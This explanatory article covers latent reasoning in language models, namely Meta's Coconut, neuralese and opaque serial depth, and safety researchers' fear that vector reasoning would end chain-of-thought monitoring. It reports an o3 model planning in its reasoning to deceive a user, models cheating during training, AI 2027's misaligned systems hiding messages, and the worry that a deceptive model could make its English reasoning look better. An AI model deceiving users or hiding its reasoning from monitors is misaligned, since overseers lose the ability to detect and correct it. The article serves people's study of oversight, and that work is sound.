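# The worry that latent-space reasoning would end readable AI reasoning

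## What is the difference between reasoning in words and reasoning in vectors?

In latent reasoning, a language model works through a problem in vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of in written words. A large language model is a program that continues text, and it does all of its calculation in vectors. Since late 2024, however, the strongest models have done their longer reasoning by writing out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, and using them to reach an answer. People can read these steps but generally cannot read the vectors, and the debate over latent reasoning is about what overseers would lose if the steps no longer appeared in words.

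### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, a fragment of a word or a single character. As Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* (2025) explains, the model converts each token into an embedding, a vector that represents the token in later calculations. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass the embeddings through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. If *h* is the vector that arrives at a layer, the layer computes *h′* = *h* + attention(*h*) and passes on *h′* + feed-forward(*h′*). The vector that a layer produces at one position is called a hidden state.

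After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final position to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, and it selects one. A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it normally produces one token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again on the longer text, until it produces a marker that ends the reply.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, applied this loop to hard problems. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the model was trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model learned to break difficult steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and change approach when stuck. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared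 with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy also rose with the time o1 spent reasoning. Each forward pass produces one token of the chain of thought, which becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the written reasoning serves as the model's working memory.

### Why long reasoning had to pass through text

Engineers fix the number of layers when they design a model, and that number limits how many steps the model can complete in a single pass when each step needs the result of the one before. Attention does not raise the limit, because at any given layer it can draw only on what earlier positions had computed by that point in the stack. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that in an ordinary transformer, only the chain of thought can carry information from later layers to earlier ones. Once the model has written a result down, the next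 pass can start from that result and use all the layers to build on it.

Repeated squaring shows why sequential steps matter. Starting from 3 and keeping only the last two digits after each squaring gives 9, 81, 61, 21. Each number depends on the one before. With large numbers and a suitable rule for taking remainders, computer scientists conjecture that no amount of parallel work can replace doing the steps in order.

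In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task and three others. Two of those, composing permutations and evaluating logical circuits, also seem to require step-by-step work, while the third, modular addition, splits easily into parallel parts. On the serial tasks, models that wrote intermediate steps succeeded with only a few layers, while models that had to answer immediately either needed many layers or failed.

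The same paper proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰ if it answers immediately. These are roughly the problems that a very shallow circuit can handle with many gates working in parallel. If the transformer can first write *T* intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can solve, provided its vectors grow slightly with the length of the input. If the number of tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the model is still limited to AC⁰. These theorems are about what some setting of the model's weights could compute. Training might not find that setting, so the experiments are useful alongside the proof.

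None of this guarantees that people can follow what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues therefore claim separately that a transformer must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand it *by default*. The transformer's architecture supports the first claim, while the second depends on training, because a model that has learned to predict human writing tends to use words as people do. Doubts about how faithfully the words reflect the underlying computation concern the second claim.

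In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person, or more often another model, reads a model's chain of thought and flags errors or signs of bad intent. Safety researchers valued it because misbehaving models often wrote down what they were about to do, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack", so a monitor could catch cases that checking only the model's actions would miss. When OpenAI launched o1, it also said it hoped the chain of thought would be useful for monitoring, provided the reasoning was faithful and legible.

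### Opaque serial depth

Suppose a model with 100 layers writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Each token takes one forward pass, and each pass can build on the last, so the final token may depend on as many as 100,000 layers of sequential computation. But the model has to write a token that a person can read after every 100 layers, so the longest unreadable stretch is 100 layers, however long the chain of thought grows. If the model instead handed a vector to the next pass, and did so 1,000 times before writing anything, the unreadable stretch could reach about 100,000 layers.

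| | Written tokens | Vectors fed back |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forward passes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Longest chain of dependent layers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Longest stretch with nothing to read | 100 | 100,000 |

The last row shows the model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent computation it can do before it must produce something readable. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) at Google DeepMind defined it formally in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers, and count the operations along the longest path between readable points. They count operations rather than layers because designs differ in how much work one layer does and in what counts as a layer.

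Their toy example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and a simple threshold function. The second takes 4, because each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights, adds the products in two rounds of pairs, and applies the threshold. The output takes 3, one for multiplication and two for addition, which brings the total depth to 9. Wider models are only slightly deeper because adding numbers in pairs takes only one more round when there are twice as many to sum.

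Strictly, a network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large model. The published figures are therefore upper bounds. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 4,490 operations for the version with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model's upper bound is less than three times as high, even though it has 27 times as many parameters.

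Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), mostly at the safety research group Redwood Research, give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer's depth in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. The depth is roughly the number of layers times (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17), where *d* is the length of the vectors, *S* is the length of the text, and each logarithm is rounded up. If the 100-layer model has vectors of 8,192 numbers and handles 131,072 tokens, the sum in brackets is 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the depth is 8,600. Feeding vectors back 1,000 times raises it to 8.6 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

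Depth matters for oversight because some kinds of thinking seem to need it. Under widely held conjectures in complexity theory, shallow circuits cannot solve certain general planning problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this to suggest that a model of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one pass. They caution that real networks may fall far short of the most efficient circuit, and that a low depth figure does not show that a model's text explains its reasoning.

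The measure also depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and then revises it over as many as 48 steps, passing both provisional tokens and vectors from one step to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that the model is about 1.1 times as deep as a comparable ordinary Gemma if those intermediate states count as readable. If they do not, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

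### What changes when a vector goes back in

Coconut, a system Meta researchers described in December 2024, feeds the model's final-layer hidden state back in as the next input embedding, without first choosing a word. This vector is called a continuous thought, and the model can produce several in a row before it returns to text.

One consequence is that a hidden state can carry far more information than a token. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, a token carries at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6, bits of information, about as much as one of the numbers inside the model. A hidden state holds thousands of such numbers. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes this comparison from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. The comparison is of capacity, and a model may not make good use of all of it.

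Training also differs, and this may matter more for readability. Developers train neural networks by backpropagation, which traces an error backwards through the calculation and adjusts each weight a little. Backpropagation can't pass through the choice of a token, because picking one item from a list is an abrupt step with no slope to follow. Reinforcement learning can still reward a chain of thought that led to a good answer, but it does so by favouring some written chains over others. When a model reasons in vectors, backpropagation can run from a later pass into an earlier one and tune the vector to be as useful as possible to the layers that receive it. Sheffield and colleagues expect this tuning to produce changes with no meaning a person would recognise, since nothing in the procedure keeps the vector close to language.

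### Hidden computation, latent reasoning and garbled text

Every language model computes without words inside a single forward pass, including models whose reasoning looks open. A model can do a lot of this hidden work, because it computes at thousands of positions in the text at once and attention lets later positions use the results, but it can only do a limited number of steps in sequence. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tests how much models can do without written reasoning. It uses 43 sets of problems and measures how long a human would take to do the tasks that a model gets right half the time. Developers can also train a model to fold several written steps into one pass. This leaves less to read but doesn't change the model's opaque serial depth, which is how many steps it can compute in sequence without writing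 anything readable.

Latent reasoning lets a model compute more steps in sequence without producing readable text. The model either carries unreadable results from one pass to the next, as in Coconut, or runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, as in looped transformers. Each repetition lengthens the unreadable computation, and a designer can add repetitions without adding layers.

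A model that still writes its chain of thought in tokens may produce text that people find hard to follow. Anthropic reported "illegible reasoning" in a few training environments while studying Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*. A monitor may do badly on such text, but Sheffield and colleagues do not count it as added depth because they wanted a measure that a company could apply to a design before training, when nobody can know how legible the text will be. They also suspect that legibility will be easier to restore while each pass remains shallow. However, if a developer trains the model to reason in new symbols with no prior meaning, they count every step in those symbols as opaque, even though the symbols are discrete, like words.

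### The word "neuralese"

The term "neuralese" comes from research on programs that communicate with each other. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) describes a game in which two cars must cross an intersection without seeing each other. The programs driving the cars exchanged vectors whose meanings came only from training. An observer could not tell from the numbers whether the cars were reporting their coordinates or only announcing when they entered and left the crossing. To interpret this neuralese, the researchers built a translator that matched a vector to an English phrase when both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

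*AI 2027* applied the term "neuralese" to a single model that passes vectors back to its own early layers. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* defines it as reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence, which excludes written language that has merely become strange. It sets the threshold at more than 10,000 major operations in sequence, such as matrix multiplications, with no readable text between them. Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers and five such operations in each, performs 470 per forward pass. At the same rate per layer, a 100-layer model would reach 10,000 after 20 passes linked only by vectors. Popular usage is looser. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, applies the term to reasoning that AIs do "in their heads", in a form humans cannot reliably understand.

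## What did Meta's December 2024 paper propose, and how well did it work?

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) proposed Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which lets a language model do its intermediate reasoning in hidden states and then answer in words. The paper gave two reasons for trying this. A model spends about the same computation on each word of a written chain of thought, although most words only make the sentences flow and a few require hard planning. Brain-imaging studies had also found that the regions people use for language stayed largely inactive during reasoning tasks.

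### Language mode and latent mode

A Coconut model switches between two modes. In language mode it works like any other language model. If *h*ₜ is the final-layer hidden state at position *t*, the model multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token) = softmax(*W h*ₜ)

The model picks a token, looks up its embedding, and uses that embedding as the input at position *t* + 1.

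In latent mode, the model skips the scoring, the choice and the lookup, and uses *h*ₜ directly as the input at position *t* + 1. This needs no extra parts because a hidden state has as many numbers as an embedding (768 in the smallest GPT-2), and a normalisation step at the end of each pass keeps those numbers from growing too large. If the question ends at position *i*, the model's inputs are the embeddings of the question's tokens, followed by *h*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₊₁ and so on until latent mode ends.

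One special marker opens latent mode and another closes it. Hao and colleagues put the opening marker straight after the question. To place the closing marker, they tried both a small classifier that decided when to end latent mode and a fixed number of latent thoughts for every question. The two methods worked about equally well, so they used the fixed number in most experiments. In those experiments, the model could not adjust how long it reasoned in latent mode, whereas o1 could write a longer chain for a harder problem.

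### Replacing written steps a few at a time

An ordinary pretrained model has never received its own hidden states as input, so Hao and colleagues introduced them gradually, starting from a model trained on written solutions. At stage *k* of training, they replaced the first *k* written steps with *k* × *c* continuous thoughts, where *c* is the number of thoughts per replaced step.

One example in the paper comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. John cuts his grass to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, and he cuts it again when it reaches 4 inches. Each cut costs $100, and the question is what he pays in a year. The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2 inches of growth, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 months between cuts, 12 ÷ 4 = 3 cuts a year, and 3 × 100 = 300 dollars. With *c* = 2, the training text changes as follows.

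| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | All four written steps |
| 1 | 2 thoughts, then steps two to four |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, then steps three and four |
| 3 | 6 thoughts, then step four |
| Final | 6 thoughts |

The training loss is calculated only on the text after the thoughts, so training shapes the thoughts to make the remaining steps and the answer easier to predict, not to encode the steps they replaced. Hao and colleagues hoped this would produce better representations of reasoning steps than human language does.

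Training this way is slow because the model has to compute the thoughts one after another. When a model trains on written text, every token is known in advance, so a single pass can handle all positions. But each continuous thought after the first needs the previous one as its input. A text with *n* thoughts therefore takes *n* + 1 passes, *n* to produce the thoughts and one to predict the words that follow. Storing earlier results saves repeated work, but the passes still have to run in order.

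### Accuracy and token counts

Hao and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Besides GSM8K, they used two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories. In ProntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement is true or false, given a list of rules such as "each yumpus is a lorpus". ProsQA, which they built themselves, has more chains of rules that don't lead to the answer. A typical ProsQA puzzle contains 23 names and categories joined by 36 links. To decide, for example, whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, the model has to find a chain of links from Tom to one of the two, usually about four links long.

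The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Coconut's counts include its thoughts, so the 8.2 on GSM8K consists of six thoughts and an answer of about two tokens. The last three rows are ablations, each removing one part of the method to see what it contributed.

| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
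| Answer only | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut, pause tokens for thoughts | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |
| Coconut, thoughts left out | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Coconut, no gradual curriculum | 14.4% (8.2) | 52.4% (9.0) | 76.1% (14.2) |

On arithmetic, Coconut scored twice as high as a model that answered immediately, but almost nine points below written reasoning. It took 0.09 seconds per problem, compared with 0.26 for written reasoning. On ProntoQA, nearly every method did well. Coconut's clearest advantage was on ProsQA, where it beat written reasoning by almost 20 points with less than a third of the tokens.

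Much of that margin came from GPT-2's poor written reasoning. On ProsQA, it scored less than a point above no reasoning, because the model often wrote links that were not in the puzzle or followed real links to the wrong category. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach repeated the comparison in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026). On GPT-2, written reasoning scored 85.3% and Coconut 99.0%. On SmolLM2-1.7B, a newer model with about 14 times as many parameters, written reasoning scored 98.3% and Coconut 100%.

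In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reran Coconut under the original settings and got 34.2% on GSM8K, 99.9% on ProntoQA and 96.3% on ProsQA, all within a point of the published scores.

Results on larger models were weaker. On GSM8K, Coconut raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2-3B from 26.0% without reasoning to 31.7%, and that of Llama 3-8B from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggested that switching to vectors is harder for larger models because they have had so much training on language. They did not report how the same two models did with written reasoning, a comparison that a company choosing between the two methods would need.

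### Alex and the claim of a parallel search

Hao and colleagues attributed the ProsQA result to a kind of search. A model that reasons in words has to choose one link to write down, and it may never recover from a bad choice. They proposed that a continuous thought could keep several possible links under consideration at once. The model would then be doing something like breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that checks everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on.

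The paper's main example is a puzzle about Alex, who belongs to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. The researchers ended Coconut's latent mode early, made it write the next step in words, and recorded the probability of each category name. After one latent thought, "lempus" led with 0.33. After two, Coconut gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which can be reached from grimpus. A model that had to write down the most probable category after the first step would have written "lempus" and continued from there. On this puzzle, the model trained on written reasoning reached a dead end and stated a link that didn't exist. Coconut ended at an irrelevant category with one latent thought and solved the puzzle with two.

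The model showed the same pattern across the test set, usually spreading its probability over several candidates after the first thought and over fewer after the second. It also told right categories from wrong ones more reliably near the ends of the chains, where there was less left to explore. Hao and colleagues concluded that delaying the choice helps, and that vectors make the delay possible.

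In theory, a vector could do this by averaging. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) summarises a construction in which thought number *i* is the average of the embeddings of every category reachable in *i* steps. For Alex, the first thought would be the average of the vectors for lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus, and the next pass would replace each with the categories it leads to. Researchers call this kind of average a superposition. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares several of Coconut's authors, analysed how training could lead a simplified transformer to produce such averages.

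The Alex figures are weaker evidence than they look, however. A probability of 0.33 shows that the model was uncertain about the next step, but any uncertain language model spreads its probability this way. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* adds that before the last stage of its training, Coconut learns from texts that start with thoughts and continue in words, so we should expect it to continue in words when interrupted. The search claim also needs evidence that the thoughts lead the model to the right answer when nobody interrupts it.

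### The ablations on ProsQA

The paper's own ablations already made it doubtful that Coconut's score on ProsQA came from searching step by step in continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues kept the gradual curriculum but replaced every continuous thought with a pause token, an identical placeholder each time. Pause tokens give the model extra positions to compute at, but they carry nothing from the end of one pass to the start of the next, so the model cannot use them to search step by step. It still scored 96.6% on ProsQA, compared with 97.0% for Coconut. With nothing in place of the deleted steps, it scored 95.5%. An earlier method called iCoT, which removes the written reasoning token by token and also feeds nothing back, reached 98.2%.

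Coconut's gains depended on a training curriculum that began with human-readable reasoning steps. When Hao and colleagues trained a model with continuous thoughts from the start, without first showing it written steps, it did no better than a model that answered immediately. It scored 76.1% on ProsQA, 14.4% on GSM8K, and 52.4% on ProntoQA, where the questions are true-or-false and guessing would score about 50%. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that such models need a curriculum to train well.

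Hao and colleagues acknowledged that computing capacity might not be the bottleneck on the logic puzzles. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues later tested this directly by removing the latent thoughts from trained models. A fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 99.0% on ProsQA with or without them, and none of the three SmolLM2 models they tried lost more than one point. They also checked which category each hidden state pointed to most strongly. In a model trained on written reasoning, this was the next link in the chain, and the final answer appeared only at the last step. In Coconut, it was the final answer from the beginning, which suggests that the model reached the answer in one pass and then copied it forward.

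*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found much the same result, a fall from 98.0% to 97.8%. It also repeated the Alex-style measurement on a model with pause tokens. That model's probabilities shifted towards the right categories just as Coconut's did, although it could not feed a thought back. The pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as a search can therefore arise without a search.

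The model might have followed the links within a single pass rather than through its thoughts. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested this by changing one link in a puzzle so that the other option became correct. A model that follows the links should change its answer too. Among puzzles they had first solved correctly, a model trained on written reasoning switched to the new answer 72.5% of the time, and Coconut did so 16.6% of the time. During training, as two and then three thoughts replaced written steps, Coconut's accuracy on unedited puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of its answers that followed the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%.

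Late in training, the model still got 96.8% of puzzles right when the changed link left the answer the same, but 20.9% when the link reversed the answer, so edits in general did not confuse it. It seems to have found a pattern in how the puzzles were made that usually indicates the right option, which makes its high score on ProsQA poor evidence of better planning.

The search claim does seem to hold for one version of Coconut. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues took small models with no earlier training in English or anything else and trained them on simplified ProsQA puzzles with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. Removing the thoughts cut a two-layer model's score from 94.5% to 13.8%. The model's hidden states favoured the correct next category but kept a good deal of probability on the alternatives, as the theory predicts. The width of the vectors mattered more than the number of layers. Of two models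 with about 15 million parameters each, the one with 2 wide layers scored 96.0%, while the one with 12 narrow layers scored 72.4% and did almost as well without its thoughts.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think ordinary pretraining works against superposition because it rewards a model for settling on a single next token. When they fed blends of several tokens to the pretrained model Pythia-1B, its last layers settled on one token, and the effect grew stronger the longer the model had trained. If they are right, fine-tuning an existing language model is an unpromising way to get a parallel search, and a company that wanted one would have to change pretraining.

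*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) instead describes Coconut as keeping all its reasoning paths open at once, because its hidden states spread further apart with each thought. That observation does not show that the spread affects the answer, and the experiments that remove the thoughts suggest that on ProsQA it mostly doesn't.

### What the thoughts did on arithmetic

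On GSM8K, by contrast, pause tokens reached only 24.1% and the version without thoughts 21.6%, so feeding hidden states back added at least 10 points. When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts from a trained model, accuracy fell more sharply, from 35.7% to 7.7%. That drop overstates what the thoughts contribute, since a model that has always trained with them may have no other way to solve the problem. They also trained a variant that occasionally returned to other stages of the curriculum, including those with written steps. It scored 30.8% with its thoughts and 39.1% without them, probably because it could still reason in words.

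Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, overwrote one thought at a time with zeros and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, the answer changed in 10% to 20% of cases or more for several of the models they tested. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, it mostly changed in fewer than 10%. Some thoughts affected the answer far more than others. In Coconut, an early thought often acted directly on the last one, whereas each step in a written solution mainly affected the next.

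The format of the question may explain part of the contrast between arithmetic and logic. Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on two versions of GSM8K, one where it had to produce the number and one where it chose between two options. They replaced all its thoughts with random noise at different points in training. As training went on, the noise changed more answers in the open version and, as on ProsQA, fewer in the two-option version. Coconut beat written reasoning on the two-option version, where its answers depended less on its thoughts, and lost to it on the open one.

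Experiments on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters also fit this. Zhang and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, using the reasoning from a different question. The swap lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4% when it used written reasoning, but accuracy barely changed with Coconut, going from 60.9% to 61.0%. But these models had only brief training with thoughts, and MMLU depends heavily on recalled facts, so they may have had little use for a working memory.

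Hao and colleagues hoped that longer chains of thoughts would solve harder problems, as longer written chains do. On GSM8K, accuracy rose as they increased the number of thoughts per step from zero to one and then two, but with three it fell slightly and training became unstable. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports a rerun with between 6 and 21 thoughts in total. Accuracy stayed between 31% and 34%, while the speed-up shrank from 3.1 times to 1.4 times. At least in this form, Coconut did not get better by thinking longer, which is what had made o1 valuable.

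### How much hidden depth Coconut added

With six thoughts, a 12-layer GPT-2 runs through its layers once for each thought and a seventh time for the first word of the answer. Its longest unreadable stretch is therefore 7 × 12 = 84 layers, compared with 12 when the same model writes out its steps. The figure of 84 assumes that nobody can decode the thoughts into words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the possibility that someone might learn to, which would bring the figure back to 12.

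Coconut did less sequential computation overall than written reasoning. On ProsQA, the model ran through about 590 layers in sequence for a written chain of 49 tokens. With Coconut, it ran through about 170 layers for 14 tokens and latent thoughts, and half of that computation was hidden from readers.

The hidden part of the reasoning was small in absolute terms. One pass through GPT-2 at its full text length has a depth of about 800 operations by Sheffield and colleagues' rule of thumb, so seven passes have a depth of about 5,600. That is less than half the upper bound for a single pass of Gemma 3 27B, which reasons in ordinary text. A model this shallow did not threaten oversight, but each further thought adds 12 layers, and the design sets no limit on the number of thoughts. Hao and colleagues called for research on building latent reasoning into pretraining, and safety researchers were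 worried by the prospect of the method working at scale.

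## Why did safety researchers take alarm?

In the weeks after Coconut appeared, few people wrote about it as a safety problem. Congdon (2024), in *Chain of Continuous Thoughts*, a blog post of 14 December, called it an intriguing way to get better answers and said the idea wasn't exactly new. On 27 December a machine-learning blogger noted how much attention the Coconut paper by Hao and colleagues had attracted that month, and mentioned in passing that written reasoning lets users check a model's steps. *Reasoning in Vectors, Not Text*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, acknowledged that vectors are harder to interpret than words but pointed out that people could still decode them.

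Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, raised an early objection on safety grounds in January 2025. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), he asked what an AI company should do if it expected to build an AI that could replace a top researcher by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. He gave high priority to keeping models' reasoning faithful and readable. He wrote that "we got very lucky" to have so much of it visible, and he wanted companies to give low priority to work such as Coconut.

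Hobbhahn's timeline helps explain why a 12-layer prototype could cause alarm. If such an AI was only two or three years away, safety researchers would have to rely on roughly the tools they already had, and he assumed no breakthrough in understanding models' internals. As long as reasoning stayed readable, his main defence was detailed monitoring of what models wrote and did. Without readable reasoning, he would fall back on "control", in which developers assume that a model is secretly working against them and build safeguards that hold anyway. He thought this would take about a hundred times as much work as Redwood Research had been doing on control.

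### Biddulph's post of 20 January 2025

Caleb Biddulph gave the fullest early statement of the worry in *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He began with the hope raised by o1, which reasoned in English that people could read by default. If researchers could make sure that the text reflected the model's actual reasoning, they could use it to supervise work too difficult to check directly. Latent reasoning could make research on this faithfulness obsolete, because it would leave no text to test or improve.

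Biddulph explained why a developer might want latent reasoning. Like Meta's researchers, he noted that much of a written chain of thought is filler, and he added that some useful thoughts may not fit into words. He was cautious about Coconut's mixed results but suspected that those on logic puzzles were a better guide to the future than those on arithmetic, because advanced mathematics and scientific research, like the puzzles, involve trying several approaches and backtracking from mistakes, which grade-school word problems mostly don't require.

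That inference looks weaker now, because later work by Jin and colleagues using edited puzzles cast doubt on whether Coconut's ProsQA score reflected any search. Biddulph himself had noticed part of the problem. He pointed out in a footnote that the version with pause tokens did about as well, and that Meta's researchers had not checked whether that version showed the same signs of parallel search.

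More generally, he also suggested that human language might turn out to limit models. He compared this to the "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI methods with human knowledge built into them eventually lose to general methods that use more computation. Making models think in English might be another case of this. Biddulph's example was a mathematician who pictures a shape and rotates it mentally for minutes at a time. Many proofs would be much harder for someone who had to do all of that in words. But the comparison to the bitter lesson is loose, because programmers wrote the rules of early chess programs by hand, whereas a language model learns language from data, and reinforcement learning already gives it some freedom over what to write.

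Biddulph thought worse designs than Coconut were possible for people who wanted to understand models. Hao and colleagues regretted that their method needed human-written steps, since ideally a model would discover the most effective thoughts by itself. Biddulph was glad that it needed them, because starting from human reasoning might steer a model away from completely alien ways of thinking. People could also interrupt Coconut partway and have it continue in words, as Meta's researchers did in the puzzle about Alex. But he warned that a deceptive model could probably detect when it was writing English and make that part look better.

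### Doubts about whether it would work

Several readers of the post thought the technique would fail for technical reasons. One called it an obvious idea that nobody had made work convincingly, and saw Meta's paper as evidence against it. The reader added that transformer training was almost a rejection of recurrence. Older recurrent networks passed a hidden state from each word to the next. Transformers replaced them largely because transformers could train on all the words of a text at once, and Coconut gave up some of that advantage.

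Another reader had looked for an independent replication and found none, but Zhang and colleagues supplied one later in 2025. The doubt about whether the method was useful has held up better. A third reader, who worked with people developing similar methods before Meta, returned to the discussion after a few months. This reader had become somewhat less convinced that reasoning in vectors was feasible yet, but still expected it to be possible in principle.

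*On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 31 March 2025) reviewed Coconut and a newer model, Huginn, which runs one block of layers repeatedly for each token. Arike called such designs a concerning development but thought it "early to freak out". He worried most that Huginn, without having been trained to, could start work on a token from the last hidden state of the previous one, much as Coconut does. This would remove any clear limit on how long it could reason without text. But Huginn's developers apparently ran their benchmarks with this feature switched off, so there was no sign that it improved the model's performance.

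### The switch to neuralese in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, *AI 2027* brought the idea to a much larger audience. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its own AI systems to speed up its research. In March 2027, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-2 help the company make several advances, including "neuralese recurrence and memory". OpenBrain adds this to the written chain of thought and calls the new system Agent-3.

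An explanatory box, with a figure from Meta's paper, compares existing models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing things down to follow a train of thought. Agent-3 can remember without writing things down. Its long-term memory also consists of vectors, and all the copies that do the same kind of job share some of these memory banks. OpenBrain's researchers can no longer read what the system is thinking, so they have to ask it to translate and summarise its thoughts, or study the vectors with limited tools. By September 2027 Agent-3 has the same difficulty with its successor, Agent-4, which it is supposed to help oversee.

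In the AI 2027 scenario, the choice of language separates the good ending from the bad one. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, said in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that neuralese "dooms alignment" in the bad ending, because researchers can read neither the systems' reasoning nor the messages they send each other. He hoped that real researchers considering neuralese would remember it as "the decision that doomed humanity". In the good ending, companies accept weaker performance and keep to English, and models too limited to plot anything themselves read what the stronger ones write. A passage quoted in *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* describes a system called Safer-1, which has the wrong goals but stays under control because its overseers can follow its English reasoning.

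Outside its story, AI 2027 was less certain. It reported no known use of the technique in any leading company's best models, and guessed that the gain was too small to justify slower training. It expected the balance to look much better by April 2027, as techniques improved and a larger share of training came after pretraining. Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate its text one token at a time anyway, so the technique would slow it less.

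They also described two other ways the story could reach the same point. Models might learn artificial languages that are more efficient than English, or developers might train the written reasoning to look nice until models became skilled at hiding messages in it. But the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, they wrote, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the whole story more optimistic.

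### What researchers expected to lose

Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, gives an example of readable reasoning revealing a model's deception. Researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the goal of minimising environmental impact, and a user then asked it to minimise costs. The model decided to deceive the user and wrote down its plan first. Without that text, Andresen points out, an observer would have seen only supplier recommendations that favoured the environment for no apparent reason.

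A model's written reasoning can give a warning before the model acts. In early 2025, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to watch for cheating by a reasoning model during training. The monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought and about 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

Written reasoning also helps investigators work out why a model gave a slanted recommendation. The model may have misunderstood the request, made a mistake or meant to mislead, and all three can produce the same recommendation. Some researchers also wanted to use written reasoning to study the effects of training. For example, if training rewards a model for breaking its developer's rules, its reasoning might show whether it persuades itself that it is following the rules or knowingly ignores them.

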